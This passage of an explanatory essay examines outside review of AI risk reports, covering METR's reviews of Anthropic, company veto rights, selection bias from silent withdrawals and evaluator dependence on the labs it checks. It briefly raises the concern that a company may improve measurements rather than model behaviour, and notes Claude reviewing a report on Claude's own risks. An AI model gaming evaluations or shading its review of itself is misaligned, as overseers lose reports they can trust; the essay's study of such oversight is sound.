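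The lack of reports becomes stronger evidence with time. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% estimate that a model can automate research in some dangerous field. If it can, the reader expects a 30% chance of credible reports within a few weeks and an 80% chance within a few months. If no reports appear, the estimate falls to about 7% after a few weeks and 2% after a few months. In its March review, METR had only weeks of public use as evidence, and it wrote that it would have been less confident without that evidence.

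This evidence doesn't depend on Anthropic's account, so it avoids the reporter's bias, as a backcheck of a factory chimney does. But it arrives too late to help a company decide whether to release a model. It will also be missing for models the company never releases, which may be its most capable ones. For those models, reviewers have to rely more on the company's own evidence and on whatever tests it lets them run.

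METR's use of outside evidence also affects how readers should interpret its severity ratings. METR calls an issue critical if it would make METR significantly disagree with the main conclusion. Since METR already agreed with the conclusion for other reasons, even a serious flaw in the argument couldn't easily reach that level. METR acknowledges that without the outside evidence, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information and rated some issues critical if the answers hadn't been good enough. The absence of critical issues is therefore partly a result of what happened after the model's release, which makes it weaker evidence of the report's quality.

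A reader who hears only that METR agreed the risk was very low could easily think METR also approved of Anthropic's method. If Anthropic then used a similar survey for a stronger model, the same flaws could lead to a wrong conclusion, and the outside evidence might no longer make up for them.

### Who could stop publication

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's March and May reviews and could ask METR to remove sensitive information. In March, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training between two models. METR considers the omitted detail unimportant to its main conclusions. It made no redactions in May.

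A company that can veto a review is both the first and the last party in the chain, because it writes the report and decides whether the judge sees the review. In Mahzoon's models of disclosure, a party between the reviewer and the judge can make the reviewer useless. Anthropic's veto gave it less power than that, because METR could tell the public that it was reviewing the report. If the review had never appeared, people could have guessed that Anthropic had blocked it.

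METR removed the companies' veto over the text for a broader project, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. The report assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored them. METR wrote the report itself, so it was the reporter rather than a reviewer. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after their comments.

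The companies still had some influence over the result:

| | Reviews of Anthropic's reports | Frontier Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the first account | Anthropic | METR |
| Company's power over publication | Could veto the review | Could withdraw before approving the use of its private information |
| Would the public know? | METR could announce that a review was under way | No, a company could leave silently |
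| Private information | METR could indicate any redactions | METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant |

The right to leave silently can bias a set of assessments even if every published one is accurate. Suppose METR assesses ten companies and finds serious problems at two. If one of those two withdraws, the public sees nine assessments, and the share with serious problems falls from 20% to 11%. Readers can't correct for this because they don't know that anyone left. There is no sign that a company left the 2026 project, but the rules would have kept a withdrawal hidden.

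METR writes that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected some of its decisions, such as how hard it pushed back against redactions. It left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Leaving out weak claims is good practice if the same standard applies to flattering ones. If METR let weak but flattering claims through, the report would be biased in the companies' favour, for the same reason that Anthropic's survey count could only go down. METR doesn't discuss how it treated flattering claims. It stands by its conclusions, and its disclosure of these pressures at least lets readers allow for some bias, although they can't tell how much.

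One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR lists several AI companies that give it access to models and tokens to run them. It therefore depends on the companies it checks, as the auditors in Gujarat depended on the factories that hired them.

### Reviews of later reports

Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports hasn't become routine. According to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026), the company changed its policy in April so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of its directors, can request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewer. This could fix one weakness of the earlier arrangement, in which only the managers who write the report decided whether it was reviewed and by whom.

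Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who covers AI, points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the trust had not used this power when Anthropic published its next risk report in August. He thinks the trust should use it next time.

The August report does contain a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude raised at least one objection that Mowshowitz shares: a company that knows in advance what it will measure may end up improving the measurement instead of the model's behaviour. But Claude may share blind spots with the people who trained it, and it was reviewing a report on the risks of Claude models. Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic concedes some of his objections in the report and then leaves its conclusions unchanged. A reviewer's objection can therefore appear in the report without reducing the bias in its conclusions.

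Outside checks of later models have covered some risks but not others. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of Anthropic's conclusions about chemical and biological weapons, notes that Anthropic gave third parties a nearly final version of the model to study several other risks, including those from autonomous behaviour. It criticises the company for not disclosing a similar independent assessment of the weapons risk.
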